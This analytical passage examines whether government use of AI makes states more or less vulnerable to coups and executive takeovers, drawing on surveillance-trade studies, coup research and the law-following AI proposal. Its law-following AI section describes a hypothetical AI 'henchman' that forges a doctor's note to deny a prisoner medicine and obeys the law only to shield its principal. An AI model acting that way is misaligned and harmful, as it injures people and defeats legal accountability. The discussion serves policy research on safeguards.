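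AI's ability to read documents quickly might help overseers more than it helps the executive, because the executive has to run the whole government, while an overseer may need to find only one unlawful order. But an executive with AI could generate large amounts of plausible paperwork to hide that order in. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and it probably depends on whether overseers have AI as good as the executive's.

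For this reason, Forethought wants legislatures and courts to use more AI. It suggests training, custom tools, fellowships for technical experts and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress. Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind Forethought's report on coups, also favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that existing checks and balances evolved to work at human speeds, and it wasn't clear they would carry over to AI.

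### Many watchers

A ruler can dismiss one auditor-general much more easily than silence all the auditors, newspapers, opposition parties and civic groups that separately examine the same records. If a ruler has an 80 per cent chance of silencing any one watcher, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of silencing all of ten watchers is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. AI could increase the number of watchers by making it cheap enough for small groups to examine the records.

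Civic groups have begun to build such tools. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) mentions the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and Amnesty International, which work with technologists on ways to identify malign uses of AI in elections and elsewhere. Forethought would like a watchdog to run an automated tracker of executive orders, emergency declarations, purchasing decisions and changes in what the government classifies. The watchdog could also systematically request the government's AI records under freedom of information law.

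Publication by many groups at once could also help opponents of a takeover act together, because everyone would know that others had seen the same evidence. Singh makes the same point about plotters' broadcasts. Hadshar thinks AI tools might let a majority coordinate faster than ever before, but she also warned that the same tools would help people planning a coup. Forethought expects tools for citizens to matter when checks on power erode gradually, but not to stop a sudden takeover with advanced military technology.

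The calculation above also fails if something can silence all the watchers at once. A ruler might ban the publication of government data, or the watchers might all depend on one AI supplier that closes their accounts. The Brazilian pilot is partly protected against such a shared failure, because each organisation runs its own copy of the software and pays for its own access to the models. But the organisations share the categories the software uses to compare prices, so a bad category from one could mislead the others.

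### AI that refuses unlawful orders

When software takes over an official's job, the official can no longer refuse to carry out an order. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want the software to refuse illegal orders instead. A law-following AI would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal orders. The proposal is mainly about future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should keep an agent out of certain government roles unless its developers can show that it rigorously follows the law, much as the law already bars some lawbreakers from government jobs. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that the proposal draws on the law of agency, which assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law.

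The alternative is what the paper calls an AI henchman, which obeys the law only to keep its principal out of trouble. The paper gives the example of a prison warden who punishes a prisoner for a disrespectful remark by forging a doctor's note to deny him medicine, which damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the software is not a legal person, the medical staff didn't know the note was false, and in some American states the government is immune. The threat of punishment does little to restrain such a system, so it matters more that the system refuses to break the law at all.

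Law-following agents could be a stronger check than the officials they replace. Nobody can bribe them, and they have no families to threaten. An official who is considering refusing an illegal order has to guess whether colleagues will refuse too, whereas identical agents would all refuse it. But one flaw, or one change to their shared instructions, could make all of them obey at once, which human officials seldom do.

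Older proposals for lawful software relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code, but current models can read the statutes themselves. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades. Passing an exam doesn't show that a model will follow the law under pressure from a president. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls it essential to verify, before giving agents government power, that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. The workshop's participants discussed at length how to test this, and the proceedings acknowledge that developers still don't know how to make AI reliably do what its principal intends.

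Deciding what counts as the law is also difficult. One possibility raised at the workshop is for an agent to predict what a court would rule. This could work well against a rogue general, but it would work badly against a president who had already filled the courts with loyalists, because the agent would correctly predict that they would approve the president's orders. A gradual takeover may also consist largely of lawful steps, and a law-following agent would carry out each of them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI does them at great speed or scale, and laws written for people may not forbid them. Making agents stricter than the law would catch more of these cases but would stop agents from doing legitimate work.

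O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider the simpler option of banning or severely limiting government AI. They take no firm position but are sceptical, because citizens would miss out on better public services. They generally prefer a safeguard that still lets the government work efficiently.

### Falling to a foreign power

Refusing to adopt AI could also make a state more vulnerable to foreign rivals. If the rivals' armies and intelligence agencies use advanced AI and the state's own do not, the rivals may find it easier to invade the state, threaten it, or weaken it by backing a domestic faction. Forethought acknowledges that some of its proposed rules may slow adoption, and says that protecting democracy "only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition". It therefore prefers safeguards that don't reduce the state's capabilities much.

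A state can fall to a foreign invasion as well as a coup, so an estimate of its vulnerability that considers only domestic plotters would miss any protection AI gives against invasion. Foreign rivals also affect how long a dictatorship lasts. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that other powers conquered Nazi Germany and eventually outcompeted the Soviet Union. If only dictatorships adopted powerful AI, fewer free countries might be strong enough to conquer or outcompete them.

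No state has yet fallen because it declined to adopt AI, so this case is still theoretical. A foreign threat gives the armed forces a reason to adopt AI, but not a reason to let one person command all of it. A small country might remain much weaker than a great power whatever AI it bought. A leader who wanted a personally loyal robot army could also use the foreign threat as an excuse to rush past objections.

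### Who adopts first

Most of these benefits require overseers to adopt AI, and critics expect the executive to adopt it sooner. By the CGU's own figures, ALICE had 891 users at the end of 2024, of whom 85.8 per cent worked in the executive, 11 per cent in the judiciary and 0.2 per cent, or about two people, in the legislature.

These numbers partly reflect what the tool is for. The CGU built ALICE for its own auditors, who make up almost half of the users, and executives employ far more people than legislatures do. But the CGU is itself part of the executive. A minister runs it, and it prepares the president's annual accounts. An internal auditor like this can catch dishonest officials whom the president also wants caught, but it is less likely to stop the president.

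In the United States, the Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 uses of AI across federal agencies in 2024, and Schneier and Sanders suspect the true number was much higher. More recently, Robles (2026), in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*, reports that the Defense Department increasingly uses AI to evaluate bids in "high-impact" cases, and that a company is suing over a contract on which it says the Army used AI improperly. This evidence shows that the executive is adopting AI quickly, but not how far behind the other branches are, because it doesn't compare them on the same measure.

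Schneier and Sanders expect AI to spread first where there is least public oversight, because many people in government can start using it without asking anyone. This is true of much of the executive, but also of some of the people who check it. A federal judge who used AI in 2024 to help interpret the wording of a law didn't need permission, and neither did the Brazilian councillor. Individual legislators and judges can therefore start quickly, but building an office that can audit a police force's AI takes much longer.

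Even so, overseers are not always the last to adopt AI. Brazil's Court of Accounts, which is independent of the executive, was already using its version of ALICE in 2017, years before chatbots became popular. The court had the advantage that the government publishes the tenders it works with. Few governments publish the logs of their police or military AI, so an overseer would need a legal right to see them as well as the software to read them.

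## The case that AI amplifies the institutions a state already has

Software that reads government files helps an auditor only if the president can't block access to them. Some researchers therefore think that the effect of AI adoption depends on the institutions a state already has. They expect strong overseers to use AI themselves and limit what the executive does with it. Where overseers are weak, they expect AI to serve whoever holds power. AI adoption would then make well-governed countries harder to seize and badly governed ones easier.

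Suppose a city installs cameras with facial recognition. The police need a judge's approval to search for a face, and an independent inspector receives a record of every search. If a minister asks for the names of everyone at an opposition rally, the judge may refuse, and the inspector will find out if the police search anyway. In another city with the same cameras, the police chief answers only to the president and nobody else sees the searches. The president can have the organisers of a similar rally arrested before they plan another, and then postpone the election with less fear of protests.

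### Who buys surveillance AI

Most of the evidence for this view concerns surveillance equipment, which governments have been buying for more than a decade. Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled the broadest data in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, whose April 2025 version covers deals from 2008 to 2021. They started with the 1,300 references in a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance and confirmed that 313 described real international deals. They then searched for other deals by the companies in the report and by surveillance firms in a financial database. Software picked out the buyer, seller and year, and a person checked each deal.

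Their main analysis covers 1,488 deals in the world's 100 largest economies, including sales to private companies, which often buy on a government's behalf. It misses secret purchases, although the researchers point out that companies announce even sales to governments such as Saudi Arabia's. They divide countries by Polity score, a rating of how democratic each one is. Those that score 7 or more count as mature democracies, and the rest as autocracies and weak democracies.

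| Findings of Beraja and colleagues | Autocracies and weak democracies | Mature democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average surveillance AI deals per country | 8.5 | 18.2 |
| Average deals with Chinese sellers | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Average deals with American sellers | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Change in the chance of a Chinese deal when unrest that year is one standard deviation higher | +7.3 to +9.7 percentage points | −5.5 to −7.4 points, not clearly different from zero |
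| Change in election quality associated with one standard deviation more Chinese imports during high unrest | −0.53 to −0.70 | −0.16 to +0.29 |

Autocracies and weak democracies made fewer than half as many deals as mature democracies, which tend to be richer. But they bought more surveillance AI than one would expect from their other high-tech imports. Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI purchases with those of 16 categories of advanced goods, allowing for the size of each economy and its distance from the seller. Autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy those other goods from a given country, but only about half a point less likely to buy surveillance AI.

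By the same comparison with other goods, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, though the margin of error puts the figure anywhere from roughly 2 to 42 points. American sales showed no such difference.

Unrest seems to prompt some of the purchases. Beraja and colleagues used a news database of about 18 million events, such as protests, threats and violence, to score each country's unrest each year, and compared each country with itself over time. In autocracies and weak democracies, Chinese deals were more likely in years of greater unrest. They found no similar rise two years earlier or in the two years that followed, and none in imports of other advanced technology. They conclude that unrest probably leads governments to buy surveillance AI. However, the estimate is only borderline statistically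 significant, and the purchases and the unrest fall in the same year, so the protests may not have come first. A government that had already decided on a crackdown might provoke protests and buy cameras in the same year.

### Why the imports may be a symptom

Beraja and colleagues also examined how elections changed in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Their index of election quality combines 27 questions, such as whether the government kept opposition leaders from running and whether it turned monitors away. They compared the years 2005 to 2007, before the exports began, with the most recent years in their data. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, heavier imports during unrest were associated with a fall in the index about as large as the typical difference between two such countries. Mature democracies showed no consistent change.

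Beraja and colleagues write that the imports and the decline "may be joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control", and they do not conclude that the surveillance systems damaged the elections. A president who fears losing power might buy cameras, import weapons and ban the main opposition candidate as part of the same plan, in which case cancelling the camera contract would not lift the ban.

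Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern around unrest, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not. Election quality also fell in autocracies and weak democracies that bought surveillance AI from the United States during unrest, though this estimate is less certain. *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (Jili, 2026) argues that treating Chinese technology as an exceptional threat overlooks the global market in intrusive digital tools. If a government that wants to watch its opponents can choose among several suppliers, its intentions matter more than which supplier it uses.

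Surveillance imports would then be a warning that a ruler is already tightening control, and an index could use them that way even if they do no harm themselves. But they may also do harm by helping rulers stay in power. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI than the median during high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. These numbers are very small, and if the imports made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

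The link with worse elections also becomes much smaller, and is no longer clearly different from zero, when Beraja and colleagues count only "smart city" systems, where the buyer is explicitly a government. The parts of the index that cover violence and election monitors show a clear decline, but the part that covers fairness does not. A separate test that follows countries year by year gives the main finding more support, including for smart city systems.

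The result for mature democracies is only limited evidence of safety. Under most sets of controls, the part of the index covering riots and violence around elections got worse there too. The estimates for the whole index are so imprecise that some are compatible with a decline as large as the one in autocracies.

### What Huawei's projects did

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Carter and Carter, comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It covers 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Carter and Carter estimated how much digital repression each recipient country would have had without a project, using data from countries that received none. This method allows for projects that take years to have an effect.

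In autocracies, Huawei's technology increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, website filtering and the repression of people for their online posts. Carter and Carter found no such effects in democracies. In an earlier version of *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* that covers only Africa, the technology may have slightly reduced human rights abuses in democracies, though the estimates were less consistent.

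Carter and Carter give two reasons why the same equipment might have different effects in autocracies and democracies. Autocrats mainly fear mass protest, so they have more reason to buy tools for finding its leaders, while elected governments have more reason to want cheap networks that help the economy. Democracies are also more likely to have privacy laws, courts that punish violations, and civic groups that mobilise when the laws and courts falter.

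How easily a country could be seized depends a great deal on which reason is more important. Good laws and courts might stop an elected president who wanted to use the network against opponents. But if most democracies were safe only because their leaders had no such wish, their record is a poor guide to what would happen under a leader who did. The study measures average effects across many governments, so it can't easily separate the two reasons. Carter and Carter acknowledge that some elected governments do seek digital tools to undermine the institutions that brought them to power.

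Both studies also cover the dangers of AI under weak institutions more fully than its benefits under strong ones. Neither measures whether courts or auditors used AI to restrain the executive. Brazil's Court of Accounts shows that an independent overseer can use AI well, but there is not yet comparable cross-country evidence that such use makes a state harder to seize.

### Eleven governments with weak legal limits

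A March 2026 study by Britain's Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network shows how quickly governments can buy surveillance AI without adequate laws to govern it. According to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), the 11 governments studied had spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car-tracking systems, including over $470 million by Nigeria, $456 million by Mauritius and $219 million by Kenya. The true total is higher, because governments often keep this spending secret. The researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine.

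The cameras typically send their pictures to central command centres. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the study, told CIVICUS in *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* that authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use the systems to identify and monitor activists and opposition leaders, even after protests have ended. In Mozambique, the government has reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition is strong. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems reduced crime or terrorism in any of the 11 countries.

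According to Wakabi, none of the 11 countries has a legal framework that can balance security against basic rights. Parliaments and the public rarely know how the systems work or who can see the data. Chinese companies supply most of the equipment, often with loans from state-linked banks, and governments then depend on the companies for maintenance and upgrades. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) notes that in Africa, corruption, impunity and rulers' appetite for power long predate AI, which fits the idea that AI made existing problems worse.

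However, the study can't show how much better laws would have helped, because it includes no country with adequate laws for comparison. Spending also doesn't closely track the weakness of a country's institutions. Mauritius has only about 1.3 million people and has long ranked among Africa's stronger democracies, yet it spent almost as much as Nigeria. The totals show how much surveillance a government can buy, but estimating a state's vulnerability also requires knowing who can search the footage and who can punish misuse.

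### Institutions that AI can weaken

The argument so far assumes that a country keeps the institutions it had before AI arrived. Critics object that adopting AI may erode the checks that are supposed to moderate it. A country could start with strong courts and a careful civil service, adopt AI safely for several years, and eventually lose both.

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, make a sweeping version of this objection. They argue that civic institutions are strong because they can adapt while keeping their rules, lines of authority and public acceptance. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, summarises their claim that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with institutions such as the rule of law and a free press. On this account, AI can do damage even when nobody misuses it. For example, a court that let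 software draft its rulings might clear its backlog quickly. But after some years its judges might be worse at spotting bad arguments, and people who lost their cases might doubt that anyone had listened. A president could then defy the court with less fear of a public outcry.

If this is right, strong institutions don't offer much lasting protection, since AI would weaken the overseers who use it as well as the people they oversee. But "fundamentally incompatible" is hard to defend when some overseers have used AI for years and seem to do their work better with it. The claim is also hard to test. A review in Jotwell points out that polls have shown trust in institutions falling year after year, so a further fall after a government adopts AI would not prove that AI caused it.

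A narrower version of the objection seems stronger. Rozenshtein notes that the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. traced the growth of US presidential power from George Washington to Richard Nixon, so the balance between institutions can shift even in a mature democracy without AI. And if Rozenshtein is right that the real limits on presidents are practical, part of what people call strong institutions is just the difficulty of running a large government. AI could remove that difficulty without anyone changing a law or dismissing a judge.

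This makes the effect hard to measure, because a rating based on a country's constitution and courts might stay the same while AI made its executive much harder to restrain. Anyone relying on the rating would then conclude that AI was safe there, even though AI had already weakened one of the reasons for thinking so. Researchers would have to measure institutional strength repeatedly and account for the possibility that AI adoption changes it.

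It is unclear how fast this erosion would happen, or whether overseers' own use of AI would make up for it. The trade data are somewhat reassuring, since mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries and showed no consistent overall decline in their elections. But those data end in 2021, before generative AI became common in government offices.

### Surveillance tools still needed people

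Mature democracies may also owe their good record to the kind of AI they bought. A facial recognition system can locate a protest leader, but an officer still has to make the arrest and a prosecutor has to bring charges. Carter and Carter note that China's digital surveillance complements older methods of repression, such as informants and hired thugs. Earlier surveillance tools therefore left in place most of the people who could refuse an unlawful order. A democracy might have stayed safe partly because its police, even with these tools, would not have cooperated with a takeover.

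A country's experience with cameras offers little guidance about what would happen if AI did officials' work, such as deciding whom to investigate and preparing the charges. The Trump administration has tried to shrink the federal bureaucracy and increasingly to automate it, according to the Washington Examiner. By April 2026, agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the AI uses in the government's inventory. Most of these probably have nothing to do with coercion, and a chatbot that answers questions about benefits doesn't help anyone seize a state.

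The need for staff has also limited some autocracies. Carter and Carter cite Steven Feldstein, who also wrote the Carnegie report, for research on governments that bought digital repression tools and then struggled to use them. A poor country may have thousands of cameras but too few trained people to watch the footage. If AI could do that work, surveillance might become more dangerous in the countries where it has so far been ineffective. That would strengthen the claim that AI makes weakly governed states easier to seize and make it less certain that strongly governed ones are safe.

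### Setting terms before adoption

Supporters of the amplification view can reply that strong institutions can set limits on AI before the state adopts it. A legislature, for example, can decide which systems the executive may buy, what it may use them for and who will check how it uses them. This is easier at that stage because the executive still needs the legislature for money and legal authority. Once a police force relies on a system every day, a legislature that wants to restrict the system has to persuade the public to accept disruption to policing.

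Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* reports the African researchers' recommendations, which are possible examples of such terms. The researchers say governments should first pass laws that define permitted uses of public surveillance, limit how long suppliers can keep data and require a judge's approval for certain kinds of monitoring. They say governments should also create independent oversight bodies and give people harmed by errors or abuse an easy way to seek redress. Wakabi adds that independent experts should assess a new system's effects on human rights before a government introduces it.

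A similar approach could preserve the human checks that surveillance tools left in place. A law might let software search police records but require an officer to sign every arrest request, and legally protect officers who refuse. It might also fund technical staff for the courts before the executive automates its own work. These terms would address both objections, as long as people still made the real decisions and the officer's signature didn't become a formality.

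The reply works best when the terms are set by laws that the executive can't change alone. In April 2025, the White House budget office directed every US agency to speed up its use of AI and remove barriers to adoption. Some of those barriers may have been pointless paperwork, but the directive shows that a new administration can quickly loosen rules that exist only as executive policy. Even a good law can fall behind the technology. A legislature might approve cameras for managing traffic and discover later that a software update lets them recognise faces.

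Countries with weak democratic institutions have the most to gain from setting terms for AI adoption early, but are the least likely to do it. Their governments may control the legislature that would write the law or appoint the judges who would apply it. Adoption might therefore widen the gap between countries with strong institutions and those with weak ones, even if everybody knew which safeguards worked.

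## The case that the effect depends on who is trying to seize power

A country's institutions may explain why AI does more harm there than elsewhere, but even within one country, the same system can make a coup less likely and an incumbent takeover more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software for monitoring army officers cuts the yearly chance of a coup from 4 to 2 per cent. The president no longer fears the army and becomes bolder, so the yearly chance of an incumbent takeover rises from 2 to 4 per cent. An index that added the two risks would show no change, because the total is still 6 per cent, even though a takeover by the president is now more likely than a coup. People who take this view therefore want each risk estimated separately before the two are combined in one score.

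Sometimes a leader can use the same AI tool both to prevent a coup and to seize more power. For example, a system that identifies disloyal colonels can also identify officials who refuse to hide an election result. In a dictatorship, the two effects may be more closely linked, because fear of a coup is one of the few things that restrains the ruler.

### Rulers who no longer fear a coup

Dictators usually depend on generals, party officials and other insiders. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, describe the threat of a coup as these insiders' ultimate means of stopping a dictator from pushing them aside. If some insiders attempt a coup and fail, the dictator learns who the enemies are and can remove them. Insiders who stayed out of the plot have a reason to accept the removals, since they might have lost their own positions if the coup had succeeded.

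In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi at first governed with a council of 12 officers, and in 1972 he let one of them become prime minister. Some council members joined army officers in a failed coup in 1975. Gaddafi then cut the council to five members, began appointing men from his own tribe to sensitive army posts, and abolished the council in 1977.

Timoneda and colleagues looked for the same pattern after 139 failed coups, using data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. They scored each dictator's personal power from 0 to 1 on eight indicators, such as whether the dictator personally controlled the security forces and appointments to high office. The score rose by an average of 0.06 in years when the dictator survived a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in years without one. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars had no similar effect, which suggests that danger alone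 doesn't explain the increase. The long-run effect is weaker, and it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard when other factors are controlled for.

Some of these dictators may have provoked the coup by grabbing power beforehand, in which case their power might have kept growing anyway. Thyne and Powell, who compiled one of the two coup datasets in the study, have also argued that failed coups can push rulers towards democracy, because sharing power removes the grievances behind the attempt. Timoneda and colleagues reply that sharing power would make it easier for rivals to organise another coup.

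An AI system that foiled a coup would also identify people for the ruler to remove. It might help the ruler more than a failed coup does, because a failed coup gives only a temporary advantage, while a monitoring system keeps working. But if the police quietly stop a plot before anyone acts, other insiders may not be frightened enough to support the ruler. False alarms could also turn loyal officers into enemies, and according to the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, false alarms are unavoidable.

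### AI and the people around a ruler

Martínez Pérez (2026), in *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, offers some of the first evidence on AI itself. He followed the spread of systems such as facial recognition and predictive policing in 65 autocracies from 2000 to 2023. He expected insiders who know they are being watched to hide their opinions and talk to one another less, so they would find it harder to bargain as a group. The ruler could then rely on fewer supporters. Consistent with this account, autocracies that adopted AI surveillance tended to have more united elites, smaller ruling coalitions and more personal rule.

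More unity at the top should mean fewer coups, and more personal rule means the leader has escaped some limits. So these results are close to what one would expect if AI surveillance made coups less likely and takeovers by the leader more likely. However, the study measures the character of regimes and doesn't count coups or takeovers. As with the imports of Chinese cameras, rulers may also have bought the technology because they were already concentrating power. The unity also might not last. If insiders are silent only out of fear, Singh's theory of coups suggests they could change sides quickly once they learned how many others felt the same.

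AI could also weaken established insiders by making other people rich. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) points to China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state promotes AI companies that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. Executives whose success depends on the leader could become an alternative base of support, which would make it easier for him to ignore the party's old guard. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go.

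### What earlier digital tools did

Governments were using digital tools against opponents long before current AI. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, describe several uses, including monitoring a regime's own officials. Chinese censors, for example, often leave up social media posts about local corruption because the posts help the central leadership see how local officials are performing.

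Frantz and colleagues built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of six practices, such as filtering the internet and monitoring social media. When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, a little more than the typical difference between cases, the chance of an anti-government protest in the following year fell by about 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 per cent. Torture and political killings tended to increase with digital repression. Frantz and colleagues think this is because better information helps governments decide whom to target.

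It is much less clear that digital repression kept dictatorships in power. Comparing different regimes, Frantz and colleagues estimated that one more unit of digital repression cut the yearly chance of collapse by about 1.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 3.7 per cent. That would be a large effect, but it was not statistically significant under other standard methods. When they compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. With only 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, they could easily have missed a real effect.

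The index covers control of what citizens do online, not surveillance of generals and ministers. Frantz and colleagues therefore give an example of insider monitoring but do not test whether it prevents coups.

*Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) focuses on threats from elites. In 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014, autocrats were more likely to stay in office if their regimes used online disinformation more actively. Yoo and Moon suggest that disinformation helps autocrats justify purges and deter or silence their rivals. If so, a campaign that falsely accused several generals of treason could both prevent a coup and remove people who had limited the ruler's power. But uprisings can also remove autocrats, so their survival alone doesn't prove that disinformation stopped any coups.

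### Why coups became rarer

Coups against dictatorships have become rarer, though technology may not be the reason. Frantz and colleagues report that coups ended roughly a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9 per cent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. These figures imply an average of more than one successful coup against a dictatorship each year before 2001, and about four in total over the next 17 years. Protests brought down a larger share of dictatorships in the later period, but the drop in the number of coups shows that this doesn't fully explain their falling share.

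Much of the decline in coup attempts came too early for digital surveillance to explain. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen a year in the 1970s and four or five a year since 2010, and notes that many military regimes disappeared in the 1980s and 1990s.

In Africa the timing fits technology better. Chin and Kirkpatrick (2023), in *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, count between 37 and 44 coup attempts in each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s, but only 23 in the 2000s, when the internet was spreading. But politics had also changed. After the Cold War, Western donors could more easily make aid conditional on democratic reform, elections became more common, and the African Union, founded in 2002, helped to make coups less acceptable. Plotters risked sanctions and being refused recognition by foreign governments. The Chinese surveillance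 exports that Beraja and colleagues studied began only around 2008, late in that decade.

Coups then returned while surveillance technology was still spreading. Chin and Kirkpatrick count 11 attempts in Africa between August 2020 and November 2022, seven of them successful. Singh argues in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that the norms against coups that developed after the Cold War have eroded. Even rulers who took power by force are at risk. Niger's junta has ruled since 2023, and on 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to it for several hours, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Digital monitoring may have stopped some plots that only the regimes know about, but the overall trend is not evidence that it did.

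### When technology helps both sides

Technology might help a ruler's opponents as much as it helps the ruler. A mobile phone helps protesters organise, but it also lets the police locate them. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, use a game-theoretic model to work out which effect is stronger. In the model, a government decides how much effort to put into stopping an opposition group before it can organise, and the group decides how much effort to put into organising. If *S* is the chance that the government stops the group early, and *G* is the chance that the group brings the government down if it isn't stopped, the government falls with probability (1 − *S*) × *G*. Better technology makes these efforts easier for both sides.

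When the opposition becomes a greater threat, the government represses more because it has more to lose. That repression leads the opposition to do less, since its work is more likely to be wasted. Making repression easier therefore discourages dissent, while making dissent easier provokes more repression. In both cases, the government puts more effort into prevention, which makes it more likely to stop the opposition early.

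A simplified version of the model with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *S* and *G* each equal one side's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let effort cost *c*/2 times its square. If technology cuts *c* from 2 to 1, the government's chance of stopping the opposition early rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and its overall chance of falling drops from 32 to 25 per cent. If *c* instead falls from 4 to 2, the chance of stopping the opposition early rises from 6 to 20 per cent, but the government's chance of falling also rises, from 22 to 32 per cent, because the opposition increases its own effort so much. The model therefore predicts more successful prevention, but not necessarily a safer government. A government that can ban tools that help only its opponents will do better.

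The opponent in this model is a group outside the government that needs to mobilise the public, so the model is more useful for studying incumbent takeovers, which mass protest can stop, than coups by officers who already command troops.

China's experience is a reason not to exaggerate the government's advantage. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report that recorded public dissent there has kept rising even as digital surveillance has expanded. In 2022, protests against the government's pandemic restrictions grew over several months despite heavy censorship. Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that there might have been even more dissent without surveillance.

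Some argue that AI helps governments that are becoming authoritarian more than it helps established autocracies. China spent decades building its system on a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police, whereas other governments can now buy important parts of it ready-made. If they are right, AI surveillance matters most in countries where a leader is already dismantling the limits on executive power, and a measure based on coups would miss the danger.

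### How openness can protect an autocrat

Some autocrats publish a lot of information despite having good reasons to withhold it. In *Why do Autocrats Disclose?*, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2018) argue that this can protect them from rivals inside the regime. When a government publishes credible economic figures, citizens learn how the government is performing and know that others have learned it too, which makes mass protest easier. A coup gives angry citizens an obvious moment to act, and the resulting uprising could remove the plotters as well as the old leader. Rivals are therefore more cautious when the public can mobilise.

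Suppose the leader takes 60 per cent of the regime's income and a group of rivals gets 40 per cent. If the rivals remove the leader, they get the larger share, but the chance of a successful uprising doubles from *p* to 2*p*, and an uprising would leave them with nothing. They can expect 0.4 × (1 − *p*) if they stay loyal and 0.6 × (1 − 2*p*) if they stage a coup, so they gain from a coup only if *p* is below 25 per cent. A leader who fears these rivals will publish enough information to raise *p* to that level, accepting a higher risk of an uprising to prevent a coup. If a coup would triple the chance of an uprising, *p* needs to be only about 14 per cent, so a leader whose removal would do more to destabilise the regime can be more secretive.

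Hollyer and colleagues measured openness by checking which of 240 economic statistics each government had reported to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. Among autocracies, a one standard deviation increase in openness was associated with a 35 to 40 per cent lower risk that a coup would remove the leader. For a new leader in one type of regime, the estimated risk in the first year was about 3.25 per cent in a very secretive country and 1.75 per cent in a very open one. The estimates are imprecise because they rest on fewer than 40 coups. One set of estimates is consistent with a reduction of 3 to 58 per cent, and another with almost no reduction. Hollyer and colleagues control for income and past coups but don't claim to have shown that openness prevents coups.

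Greater openness protects an autocrat only from some threats. In earlier work with the same measure, the three researchers found that a one standard deviation increase was associated with a 38 to 61 per cent higher chance that the country would become a democracy. But as long as the public doesn't protest, a leader can more freely take power from rivals who are afraid to act. A tool that looks like a check on the government, such as a chatbot that helps citizens understand official statistics, could therefore make an autocrat safer from a coup.

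If a ruler uses AI to make protest almost impossible, coup plotters no longer need to worry about setting off an uprising. Digital repression might protect the ruler from the public but increase the danger from the army. This could be one reason why Frantz and colleagues found a clear effect on protest but not on how long regimes last, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### Uses that may lower both risks

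An independent audit that uses AI might make both coups and incumbent takeovers harder, provided that parliament and the courts, and not only the president, see the results. It could catch a colonel diverting fuel to an unauthorised unit, or a president paying for a private guard out of a disaster fund.

Research on autocracies gives this idea some support. Hollyer and colleagues describe a model by Boix and Svolik in which coups are less likely when insiders can see whether the leader is trying to gain more power. Insiders sometimes attempt a coup only because they suspect the leader is about to move against them. Reliable information could reassure them if they are wrong and let them object early if they are right, which gives the leader less reason to try. This mechanism works by informing the elite about the leader, whereas publishing economic statistics relies on the threat of an uprising.

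However, many steps towards personal rule are not secret. Timoneda and colleagues point out that everyone in a regime notices when a dictator promotes loyalists or sets up a new paramilitary force. Gaddafi's rivals knew without an audit that he had abolished their council. An audit also can't restrain a leader if the people who read it are too weak to act.

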